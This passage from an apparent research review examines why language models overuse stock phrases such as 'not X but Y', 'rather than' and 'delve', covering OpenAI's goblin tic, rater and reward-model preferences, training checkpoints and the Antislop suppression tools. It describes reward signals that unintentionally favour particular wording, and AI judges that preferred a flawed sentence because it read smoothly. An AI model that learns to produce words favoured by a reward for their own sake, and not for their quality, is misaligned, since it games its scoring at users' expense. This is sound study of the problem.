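Persona training had a larger effect outside the persona when the model already had the habit. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins when it had no special instructions, and it then mentioned them in 46% of answers under other instructions. Further training under a persona raised that figure to 68%, whereas the same persona training had almost no effect outside the persona in a model without the earlier training. This may help explain the spread at OpenAI, whose models were already mentioning goblins in ordinary conversations, although OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning and Zhao's team used imitation.

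OpenAI also describes a loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. Some of the playful answers that earn high rewards mention goblins, so the model writes more answers like them during training. Developers reuse some of its answers as examples for SFT, and a model that imitates them learns to mention goblins even if no reward favours it. When staff searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

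OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention such animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI explained it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

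The investigation is good evidence that rewarding a general style can unintentionally promote a particular word, and that the word can spread to settings where the reward never applied. It is weaker evidence of how much each step contributed. The answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the word could have spread just because it appeared in answers that were rewarded for their other qualities, as the theorem of Shapira and colleagues allows. OpenAI has not published a comparison between models trained with and without the reward, or with and without the filtered data.

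Nobody has published a comparable trace for negative parallelism, and the goblins are an imperfect guide to it. They were concentrated in one setting of one company's product, and a simple word search could find them. Negative parallelism takes many forms and appears in ordinary answers from several companies' models, so a single badly designed reward is an unlikely cause. The companies would need to have something in common, such as raters and AI judges with similar tastes, or training data that already contained the habit. It is unclear whether people or a model scored the Nerdy answers, so the goblin case doesn't show that human raters like stock phrases. However, Zamaraeva and colleagues found modest preferences for several contrastive forms in public rating data, and if commercial raters share them, training with a small β could turn those preferences into a habit.

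## Do raters, reward models and AI judges prefer the phrases?

Raters, reward models and AI judges prefer the phrases in most published tests, but people's preference is small and varies from phrase to phrase. Some tests compare the chosen and rejected answers in real preference data. An answer that contains a stock phrase may win because it is also more accurate or better organised, so the comparison can't show that the phrase made it win. Other tests use *minimal pairs*, two versions of a text that differ only in the phrase. If the verdicts differ, the edit must be the cause, although it may change more than the researchers intended.

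### Single words

The earliest experiment was inconclusive. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) studied 21 words, including "delves", "showcasing" and "underscores", that ChatGPT overused and that had surged in biomedical abstracts for no obvious reason. They had GPT-3.5 write two new versions of each of 30 real abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none, and asked 201 people in India which version they preferred. Each saw only five of these pairs, mixed with decoy pairs in which neither version contained the words.

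Juzek and Ward removed careless and hurried responses, which left 607 ratings of the 30 pairs. Raters slightly preferred the versions without the overused words, but a difference that size would arise by chance about 17% of the time. In half of the pairs, one version used "delve" in its first sentence, and raters chose that version about 42% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, but there were too few ratings to distinguish this from 50%.

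Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots. They also blame their materials, because making GPT-3.5 use "surpasses" in an abstract where it doesn't fit makes the abstract worse. The sample was also too small for the effect they were looking for. A share estimated from 607 ratings has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the study would probably have missed a true preference of 52% or 53%.

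In their next experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*) stopped forcing words into the text. They took keywords from 50 abstracts and had an assistant version of Llama, Meta's open model, write 500 short abstracts from each set. They scored each text by counting the words that the assistant used more than its base model did, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They discarded every text that contained any of the 21 notorious words. For 30 of the keyword sets, they paired the highest-scoring text with the lowest-scoring one of similar length. The two groups averaged 105 and 104 words.

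This time they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. Those who remained chose the text with more overused words 52.4% of the time. Ward described this to Science Friday as a "very slight preference".

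By a simple test, a departure from 50% as large as this would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But that test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4%, and the figures they report imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is then only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. (They report a far more significant result for this analysis, but it comes from comparing 52.4% with zero.)

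Preferences also varied by word. When the higher-scoring text contained "nuanced", people chose that text only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The use of "nuanced" had increased the most between the base model and the assistant, so participants may have noticed it and marked it down, as they apparently did with "delve". Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and say that it needs more data.

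The two texts in each pair were separate compositions, so they differed in more than a few words. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that patterns such as "It's not about X, it's about Y" might appear alongside the overused words and account for some of their votes, although they found no sign of this when they read the pairs. They also paid participants about $15 an hour, while commercial raters are often underpaid and under time pressure. If rushed raters treat certain words as a quick sign of quality, as Juzek and Ward suggest, the preference inside companies could be larger. Even a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1, and preference tuning with β = 0.1 would turn that into a 2.6-fold increase in the odds of such wording.

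### "Rather than" in preference data

Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for contrastive phrases in four public datasets of English answers. For each pair of answers, they recorded which phrases appeared in the chosen answer and which in the rejected one. They then estimated how much a phrase changed an answer's odds of being chosen, holding length constant because raters tend to favour longer answers.

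The table gives the resulting odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the phrase made no difference. A ratio of 1.37 means that, of two equally long answers, the one with the phrase would win about 58% of the time.

| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
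| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

"Not only X but Y" was the only contrastive phrase that raised an answer's odds of being preferred in all four datasets. "Rather than" did so in three, most strongly in the two that people rated, but it made no difference to GPT-4's choices. Both AI judges tended to reject answers with "instead of" and "not X but Y", while HelpSteer3's human raters favoured every kind of contrastive phrase. So AI judges don't seem to prefer contrastive phrases in general, and human raters come closer to doing so.

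These results don't establish that people like the phrases more than AI judges do, because the datasets also contain different requests and answers. The analysis controls only for length. The Tülu 3 answers came from 24 models, and if the stronger models used "rather than" more often, GPT-4o would appear to prefer the phrase even if it didn't affect GPT-4o's choices.

That uncertainty matters less for predicting the effect of training on the data. Given Shapira and colleagues' theorem, training on these datasets could make a model use "rather than" more often whether or not raters liked the phrase, although the size of the effect would depend on what else the training rewarded.

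### Reward models and edited sentences

To separate the phrase from the rest of the answer, Zamaraeva's team tested four open reward models on 424 sentences from research papers, each containing "rather than". They scored each sentence in three versions, which an invented example can illustrate:

- *Original:* We tuned the threshold on new data rather than on the test set.
- *Deleted:* We tuned the threshold on new data.
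- *Control:* We tuned the threshold on new data drawn from three public sources.

Deleting the clause also shortens the sentence and removes information. To control for this, Claude Opus 5.5 replaced each clause with one that contained no contrast and was within one word of the original's length. The input to the reward models was the preceding sentence of the paper, a request for the next one, and one of the versions as the answer.

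| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Control minus deleted | Original minus control | Sentences where original beat control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 70% |

All four models gave the original a higher average score than the version without the clause. The control achieved between 54% and 70% of that gain, so much of it was a reward for saying more. But the original still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher than the control. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the models would choose the original over the control in about 56% to 76% of comparisons, a stronger preference than most in the human data. The three versions sounded about equally positive, and adjusting for tone did not remove the original's advantage.

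This is the best evidence in English that a reward model can favour the clause for something other than its length. It doesn't prove that the contrast itself raises the score. The original clause came from someone who knew the paper's subject, whereas Claude had to invent something to fill the space, and a reward model might score the invented detail lower. Because each sentence had only one replacement, the test can't separate the effect of the contrastive form from that of the particular alternative the writer rejected. For the 90 sentences from 2019, the advantage over the control was clear in only two of the four models.

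Two of the researchers had also labelled uses of "rather than" that annoyed them. Three of the four reward models gave the clause a larger bonus in uses that annoyed one researcher than in uses the same researcher accepted, even after adjustment for length. There was no such difference with the other researcher's labels.

### An instruction to be honest

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the phrase appeals to raters because it makes an answer seem honest. The UltraFeedback dataset can be used to test part of this idea, although it wasn't built for that purpose. It contains 256,000 answers from models that were given a randomly chosen extra instruction with each request, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Any average difference between answers written under these two instructions should therefore be due to the instruction.

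Models told to be honest were more likely than models told to be helpful to use "rather than" (odds ratio 1.15). If 10% of the helpful answers contained the phrase, about 11.3% of the honest ones would. The honest models' odds were also 34% higher for "not X but Y" and 13% higher for "instead of", but 32% lower for "not only X but Y". The team recorded its prediction about "rather than" before running the test.

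"Not X but Y" corrects or qualifies a claim, while "not only X but Y" often inflates it, so the pattern makes sense if models treat honesty as a reason to qualify claims and avoid inflating them. But an instruction to state an explicit level of confidence didn't make any of these phrases more common, so the pattern wasn't a general effect of expressing uncertainty.

This experiment changed what the models wrote, so it can't show what raters prefer. Its results also don't fit the preference data very well. GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers for honesty, among other things, yet its ratings neither favoured nor penalised "rather than". The phrase that raters favoured most consistently, "not only X but Y", is the one that the honesty instruction made rarer. At most, honesty could explain the appeal of some contrastive phrases. The models were also from 2023, and an instruction in a request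 may not have the same effect as months of training on honesty ratings.

### The Mandarin construction

Peng and colleagues tested *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") in answers from the five commercial models they had studied. They edited a sentence in each answer and asked reward models and AI judges to compare the versions. The two main edits reversed the order or kept only Y. In their example about the slow computer, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" could become "The bottleneck is disk I/O, not the CPU" or "The bottleneck is disk I/O".

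Even for optional uses, three of five open reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) preferred the original order to the reversed one in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. ArmoRM preferred the original less strongly, and InternLM2 preferred the reversed order.

An edit can make a sentence clumsy, so the team also had another model, HY3, score the versions on 24 aspects of quality. The next table shows how often each reward model preferred the original, leaving out ties. It covers only pairs in which HY3 gave both versions equal scores on every aspect that applied.

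| Reward model | Original preferred to reversed order | Original preferred to Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

Each figure is based on only 57 to 71 pairs before ties are removed, and Skywork scored 39% of its pairs in the order comparison as ties. Still, the first three models' preference for the original order is large enough that it is probably not due to chance. Matching also depends on HY3, which might miss clumsy edits that the reward models penalise. The reversed sentence may interrupt the flow because it ends with X, while the next sentence usually takes up Y.

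Both versions in the order comparison are negative parallelisms, so a preference between them can't show whether a reward model favours the figure in general. The comparison with Y alone is a closer test of that, and OffsetBias and InternLM2 showed almost no preference in it. However, dropping X also makes the answer shorter, and Peng's team had no length-matched replacement. The English test did have one, and that replacement accounted for more than half of the gain.

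The reward models disagree with each other, so these results may not generalise to commercial ones. The English and Mandarin studies together tested only eight models, since one of the Skywork models appears in both. Commercial developers train their own reward models on private judgements, and InternLM2 shows that a reward model can have the opposite preference in word order.

### AI judges and unnecessary corrections

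Some companies use AI judges alongside or instead of human reviewers, according to Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University whom Oremus interviewed. Peng and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to compare the same versions, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first answer. They converted the verdicts into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie and 0.75 is a slight preference for the original.

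Claude averaged 0.63 when the alternative was Y alone and 0.57 when it was the reversed order. GPT-6.1 Sol was much closer to neutral, averaging 0.52 in both comparisons for uses where nothing in the context had suggested X.

Neither judge favoured the construction more when the answer needed it. In the comparison with Y alone, Claude's score was 0.632 for needed corrections, 0.630 for those that rejected something nobody had suggested, and 0.638 for those that repeated a point already made. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores also varied little across the three kinds. The judging instructions mentioned relevance and concision, so a judge following them could have marked down the unnecessary corrections.

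However, errors in the labels could hide a small difference, because uses put in the wrong group would make the groups' scores more alike. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also produced the labels, which the researchers then audited. Two people with a background in linguistics independently sorted 100 cases and agreed on the main category in 77. Even so, the same model could sort the uses when it had a detailed procedure to follow, but showed no sign of making the distinction when it judged whole answers.

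That may be part of a more general weakness in judging writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that leading models barely beat random guessing on a benchmark of writing quality. A reward model trained for the task reached 74% accuracy, so the problem may lie in how developers train and instruct their judges.

### Mandarin answers in public preference data

Peng and colleagues also searched the preference data for two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Chosen answers contained *bushi X, ershi Y* 14.7% more often than rejected ones in the Tülu data and 26.5% more often in the OLMo data. Both percentages rest on very few answers. The phrase appeared in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers among Tülu's 271,958 pairs, and in 253 chosen and 200 rejected answers among OLMo's 376,910 pairs.

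Chance could easily produce a difference of 11 answers. It is a less likely explanation for the larger difference in the OLMo data, but that difference may come from the language of the answers. If someone asks a question in Chinese, a judge will probably prefer an answer in Chinese, and only Chinese answers can contain the phrase. When the researchers adjusted for length and for the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios became 0.95 for Tülu and 1.04 for OLMo. Both margins of error include 1, so neither dataset gives good evidence of a preference for the phrase.

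The two results aren't independent either, because nearly all of the Tülu requests also appear in the OLMo data. Counting occurrences instead of answers would be less reliable, because one chosen answer in the Tülu data contains 41 of the 145 occurrences on the chosen side.

### Nuance, confidence or flow?

Chakrabarty told Oremus that human reviewers may have given high marks to answers with negative parallelism, and Oremus suggests they took it for nuance. Boggia proposes nearly the opposite, that raters like answers that sound confident and incisive, and that a correction ending on a stronger word sounds very confident.

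*Human feedback is not gold standard* found that an assertive style strongly biased people's judgements of whether a text was factually accurate. It also gives preliminary evidence that training on preference scores makes models more assertive. The popularity of "not only X but Y" fits Boggia's proposal, since that form usually leads to a larger claim. "Rather than" often limits a claim, so its appeal to human raters fits the nuance proposal better. Different forms may have become common for different reasons.

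Peng and colleagues print two comments from an AI judge explaining why it preferred the original order. One is about a victory speech for a swimmer who had long struggled with injury. In the speech, the swimmer says that what came to mind was not the moment of touching the wall but every morning of the past few years. The judge called this "more natural", with "more emotional impact". The correction was needed here, because a new champion could be expected to think of the finish.

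The other was a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title. It denies that the title came from Messi having "finally won" and calls it a redemption after more than twenty years. Nobody had reduced the title to winning, and a team does get the title by winning the final. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

Neither comment mentions nuance or insight, and in the Messi case the judge favoured the sentence despite a flaw in its reasoning. That is evidence against the nuance proposal, at least for this judge, and in favour of rhythm and emotion. The OffsetBias scores also support this, because they were clearly higher for one order than the other but hardly depended on whether the answer mentioned X at all. But two comments are a very small sample, and a model's stated reason may not be what determined its choice.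 The comments also come from an AI judge, whereas Oremus was trying to explain the choices of human reviewers, who may have liked the same sentences for other reasons.

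## At which stage of training do the phrases appear, and can later training remove them?

The preference hypothesis predicts that the phrases become more common during preference tuning, while the reasoning hypothesis predicts an increase during RLVR. Researchers can test both by giving the checkpoints from each stage the same requests and counting the phrases in the answers. An increase between the base model and the SFT checkpoint would suggest instead that the model learned the phrases from the example answers used in SFT.

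### A small rise in Mandarin

Peng and colleagues gave 12 checkpoints from five families of small open models the same Chinese requests they had sent to the commercial models. *Bushi X, ershi Y* became more common at every step they measured. The table shows the change in uses per 10,000 characters.

| Family | From base model to SFT | From SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no DPO checkpoint |
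| Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no DPO checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no DPO checkpoint |

If training had no effect on the phrase, all five families would show this rising order by chance about once in 290 times. The increases are small, though. The five commercial models ranged from 1.10 to 3.13 on the same measure. Tülu 3's gain during DPO would amount to about 15 more uses in a thousand answers of 1,000 characters each.

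Some of the increases also depend on how the team counted. If answers that ran on to the length limit are left out, OLMo 2 used the phrase less after SFT than before. Much of MiMo's increase comes from answers that repeated the phrase many times. The language of the answers may matter too, because the measure counts characters in any script. A checkpoint that answered more often in Chinese would score higher even if its Chinese style had not changed.

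Most of these models didn't overuse the phrase even after training. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 times in the human texts.

### Base models and assistants

The difference is much larger for single words. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and the assistant that Meta made from it, continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the assistant used it 51.4 times. The rate for "firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2, and for the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9.

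The percentages can be misleading, since 0.6 per million means only one or two uses in the base model's whole output. But the assistant used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more than the real second halves of the abstracts did. They include 28 of the 32 words that earlier researchers had listed as typical of chatbots. A few are on the list only because of the abstracts' topics. For example, the assistant picked up "radar" from abstracts about radar, and the base model did not.

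Grammar shows a similar contrast. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave models 500 words of human text to continue and measured 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. Assistants differed from human writing more than base models did. According to a summary of some of the figures in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), assistants used present participial clauses (", highlighting its importance") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "reliance", 1.5 to 2 times as often.

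*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also reports that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to human style overall. The result can depend on the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token. When GPT-3.5 Turbo continued a text at a temperature of 1, its style was very close to human writing. At 0, where it always picks the most probable token, it ranked second to last among the models in closeness to human style. Peng's team used temperatures of 0.1 and 0.7, so their counts might have been different at 1.

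These comparisons make pretraining an unlikely source of most of the overused words, but they can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, because an assistant has been through both. Juzek and Ward attribute the words to preference tuning, arguing that nobody has shown that SFT causes overuse. The Mandarin results weaken that argument, because in three of the five families the only recorded increase came with SFT.

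### No rise in English papers

Zamaraeva and colleagues gave three checkpoints of Tülu 3 the same paper-writing task as the commercial models. They left out nine papers because the SFT checkpoint had refused or written only a stub. The table shows uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the remaining papers.

| Source of the abstracts | Original authors | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
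| 45 papers from 2019 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 46 papers from 2026 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Neither DPO nor RLVR consistently increased the rate. For the 2026 abstracts, the rate was highest after SFT, although slightly fewer papers contained the phrase then (11, compared with 12 and 13 later), so a few papers must have used it heavily for their length. "X, not Y" hardly appeared at any stage.

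This result counts only weakly against both leading hypotheses. The checkpoints wrote only about 1,300 to 1,700 of the requested 6,400 words. Across all 100 papers, they used "rather than" 23, 21 and 26 times, too few to rule out a modest rise or fall at either step. Tülu 3 also doesn't write out reasoning before it answers, so its RLVR stage can't show whether phrases spread from reasoning into answers.

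### Why the two studies can disagree

Both teams tested Tülu 3 before and after DPO, and only the Mandarin phrase became more common. The teams counted different phrases in different languages. In Tülu 3's preference data, GPT-4o slightly favoured "rather than" but disfavoured "not X but Y", the closest English equivalent of the Mandarin phrase. The Mandarin phrase was so rare in that data that DPO could hardly have taught it directly. It may have become more common along with something else that DPO encouraged, such as a more emphatic style.

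The tasks also differed. The Chinese requests included general questions and creative writing, and a research paper may require different writing habits. Peng's team gave four sets of requests equal weight, although one contained 683 requests and another only 78, so a few extra uses in the smallest set could move the average noticeably.

Neither study shows what caused a change. Each stage of training changes the data, answer length and tone at once, and the researchers tested only one training run per model. Peng and colleagues propose that developers train the same SFT checkpoint several times, with the same requests and the same amount of training, changing only whether the preference pairs contain the phrase. If the models then used the phrase at different rates, the pairs would be the cause.

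The commercial models use "rather than" heavily, and Tülu 3 does not. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from commercial developers' preference data and training goals, but Tülu 3's age or its lack of separate reasoning could also explain the difference.

### How Antislop finds and blocks phrases

Removing a phrase is a more direct test than comparing checkpoints, because researchers change the model themselves and observe the effect. If a little preference tuning can make a phrase much rarer, preference tuning could plausibly have made it common. If the model performs its tasks just as well without the phrase, the phrase wasn't necessary for them. Neither result would prove where the phrase came from, since training might remove it through a different process from the one that introduced it.

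*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduces tools that find a model's overused phrases, block them and then train the model to avoid them.

The tools find the phrases by having a model write 2,000 pieces of fiction, then dividing the frequency of each word, word pair and three-word sequence by its frequency in human text. In fiction by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human text, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" was about 1,200 times as common. The ratios are this high partly because people almost never use these expressions.

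The search for word sequences skips very common words, so it would largely miss negative parallelism, which consists mostly of words like "not" and "it", and the team wrote separate search patterns to find it. "It's not X, it's Y" was 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human writing.

The second tool, a *sampler*, blocks the listed phrases while the model is writing. An obvious way to do this is to forbid a phrase's first token, but that also blocks innocent words. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", forbidding "cat" removes every other word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler therefore waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and has the model choose again:

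new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Here s is a strength between 0 and 1. At low strengths, the phrase can still appear if nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", only 0.0005. With s = 0.2, "tapestry" drops to 0.0099. The sampler also discards any candidate less than a tenth as probable as the leading one. "Mural" is still only a twentieth as probable as "tapestry", so it is discarded and the model writes "tapestry".

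At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase from Gemma's fiction, and a quality score from GPT-5 rose slightly. Forbidding the first token of each listed phrase instead lowered that score from 68 to 28 out of 100 when the list contained 8,000 phrases. The sampler also reduced "not X, but Y" to zero in Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Output was 69% slower with 1,000 phrases on the list and 96% slower with 8,000, because the model has to keep going back and rewriting.

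### Training the phrases out

To avoid that drawback, Paech and colleagues trained the model itself. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example. If the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and is about to add "Elara", "Elara" is the rejected token, and the chosen tokens are plausible alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya". The training preference applies to the exact token where the phrase begins.

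The training works on *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of an alternative minus the logit of the rejected token. Training minimises a weighted average over the alternatives of

ln(1 + exp(m − Δ))

where m is a target margin. The weight is (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1, so it reaches zero once an alternative leads by the full margin. The pressure then stops. Two further penalties keep logits near their original values. The first gives the chosen and rejected tokens some room to move, while the second holds the rest of the vocabulary much more tightly.

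The team also trained Gemma with DPO on the same preference pairs.

| Training | Phrases on the list | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| Antislop | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| Antislop | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 88.8% before either kind of training, 87.6% to 88.9% after Antislop training and 84.7% to 86.4% after DPO. The listed phrases therefore contributed little to its accuracy on these problems. Antislop training also removed 89% of listed phrases in Mistral Small, but only 66% in Llama 3.3 70B, where the team trained only the final layer because the model deteriorated easily.

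The DPO rows, which matter most for the preference hypothesis, show that preference tuning can cut the use of thousands of phrases about fivefold when the preference pairs target them. Commercial developers use much less specific pairs, so this result doesn't show how preference tuning affected their models.

AI judges supplied the quality scores, and such judges can be poor at rating prose. The training results also cover only words and short phrases. Paech and colleagues describe negative parallelism as difficult to train out, and report removing it only with the sampler. One likely difficulty is that the pattern often starts with an ordinary word such as "It", and penalising that word would also affect many harmless sentences.

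### An instruction and an adapter

Asking the model to avoid the phrases can also work. Boggia had three sizes of Claude write 72 short Italian texts, half of them with an added line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the Italian forms of "It's not X. It's Y" and "not X but Y". The table shows uses per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction |
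|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% |

Each number comes from only 12 texts, and the reduction in promotional text could easily be due to chance. With the instruction, the two larger models stopped using the figure altogether, while the smallest only halved its use. Averaged together, these results are what Boggia notes as close to the human rates of about 14 for oratory and 12 for argument. The smallest Claude's result partly supports the warning by Paech and colleagues that telling a model to avoid certain words has limited effect and can backfire.

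Boggia then trained an *adapter* for Qwen2.5 7B, another small open model. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes a model's behaviour while the model's own numbers stay fixed. The first attempt used DPO on 570 pairs, each with an emphatic and a plain version of the same content. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but it used the figure more often in new texts, with the rate rising from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. The second attempt used SFT on only the plain versions from a larger set of 797 pairs, and cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7.

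The failed attempt is consistent with the Antislop results. DPO only requires a model to widen the gap in probability between two given texts, which it can do without becoming less likely to use the figure in its own writing. The Antislop pairs came from the points where the model was about to write a listed phrase, so training on them acted directly on that choice.

In the successful attempt, training a model to imitate a few hundred plain answers nearly eliminated a sentence pattern. Training on answers full of the pattern could presumably spread it, as mentions of goblins spread in the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained. This makes the increase after SFT in the Mandarin study easier to believe.

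An operator can also apply the adapter at partial strength. In a further test, the overall rate fell from 61.4 with the adapter off to 23.4 at half strength and 4.7 at full strength. At three-quarters strength, the rate for argument was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate, while the rate for oratory had already reached zero. The rate for promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength before it fell, but each figure is based on 12 texts, so that rise may be noise. Boggia read some of the adapter's texts and found them coherent, but did not measure whether their meaning had changed.

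A complete ban on the figure of speech would remove justified uses along with optional ones. Peng and colleagues judged that 141 of the 307 uses in the commercial models' Mandarin answers, or 46%, made a correction that the context called for.

### Does a suppressed phrase return in another form?

Boggia and Paech's team counted only the forms they had tried to suppress, so they could have missed a switch to "Y rather than X". Zamaraeva and colleagues expect such switches. They argue that if models use contrasts to sound careful, banning one form would lead them to use another for the same purpose.

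Their best evidence comes from the papers that models revised after a review. In these, GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" less but "X, not Y" more. Other models added "X, not Y" without using "rather than" less. The table shows how often "X, not Y" appears per 1,000 words in papers written from 2026 abstracts.

| Model | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.42 | 1.94 |
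| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

To see whether one form was replacing the other, the team matched each Claude sentence containing "rather than" with the closest sentence in the revision. The three Claude models removed the phrase from 158 sentences and replaced it with another contrastive form in only 29. Most of the additional "X, not Y" constructions appeared in new sentences. This looks more like a general increase in contrastive phrasing than like substitution.

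The reviews may explain it. They criticised methods and evidence, and a model that can't run new experiments can respond by claiming less. In Claude's papers, the share of sampled uses of "rather than" that served to disavow a stronger claim rose from 11% to 23%. In GPT-6 Sol's, it rose from 6% to 26%. But nobody had asked the models to avoid "rather than", so the revisions don't show what a ban would do. Testing that would require blocking one form and counting all the others.

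Human authors don't seem to treat the phrase as a fault to correct either. Zamaraeva's team compared the first and latest versions of 793 papers from 2026. The average rate of "rather than" rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.99 per 1,000 words; it increased in 333 papers and decreased in 346. In the wider set of 807 papers whose changes the team traced, authors added the phrase in 1,156 passages but cut the "rather than" clause and left the words before it intact in only 86.

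## Are the phrases reasoning text that has surfaced in the answer?

The reasoning hypothesis has two versions. *Literal leakage* occurs when text that a model wrote for itself or for its user ends up in the finished document. *Transfer of style* occurs when the model picks up a way of writing from its own reasoning and uses it in the document, without leaving any stray text. Literal leakage certainly happens, but it can't explain the stock phrases, because they are also common in documents with no leaked text. Transfer of style could explain them, but the evidence for it is thin and some evidence contradicts it.

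### Text meant for someone else

In early 2024 the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a paper on lithium batteries whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". In a *Radiology Case Reports* article the same year, a sentence about treatment broke off into an apology for having no patient data, "as I am an AI language model". Wikipedia's guide to AI writing also lists citation codes such as "turn0search0". ChatGPT writes these codes for its website to turn into links, but they can remain in the text when someone copies it elsewhere.

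The phrases are all part of a chatbot's reply to its user, not its reasoning text. The authors copied too much of the reply.

Reasoning leaks into an answer because of a fault in the software or the model. For example, if a program deletes the special markers in GPT-OSS's output but keeps the channel names and doesn't separate the reasoning from the answer, the user sees something like "analysisThe user wants a short toast" and later "assistantfinalTo Anna and Tom!"

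Reasoning can also appear in an answer after someone has switched it off. Ronacher explains that DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, turns reasoning off by writing the end-of-reasoning marker itself, so the model starts with the answer. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a variant in which the reasoning block contains only a statement that the thinking is finished. Neither method changes the model, which may still start reasoning. It then sometimes writes a second end marker, but if it doesn't, the software can't tell where the reasoning stops and the answer begins.

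How well a model keeps reasoning out of its answers also depends on its training examples. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compares models trained on 40,000 examples, some with reasoning and some without. With reasoning turned off, the models wrote much longer answers if the two kinds of example had covered the same questions than if they had covered different ones. The longer answers were hardly more accurate (62% against 61%).

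### The argument from elimination

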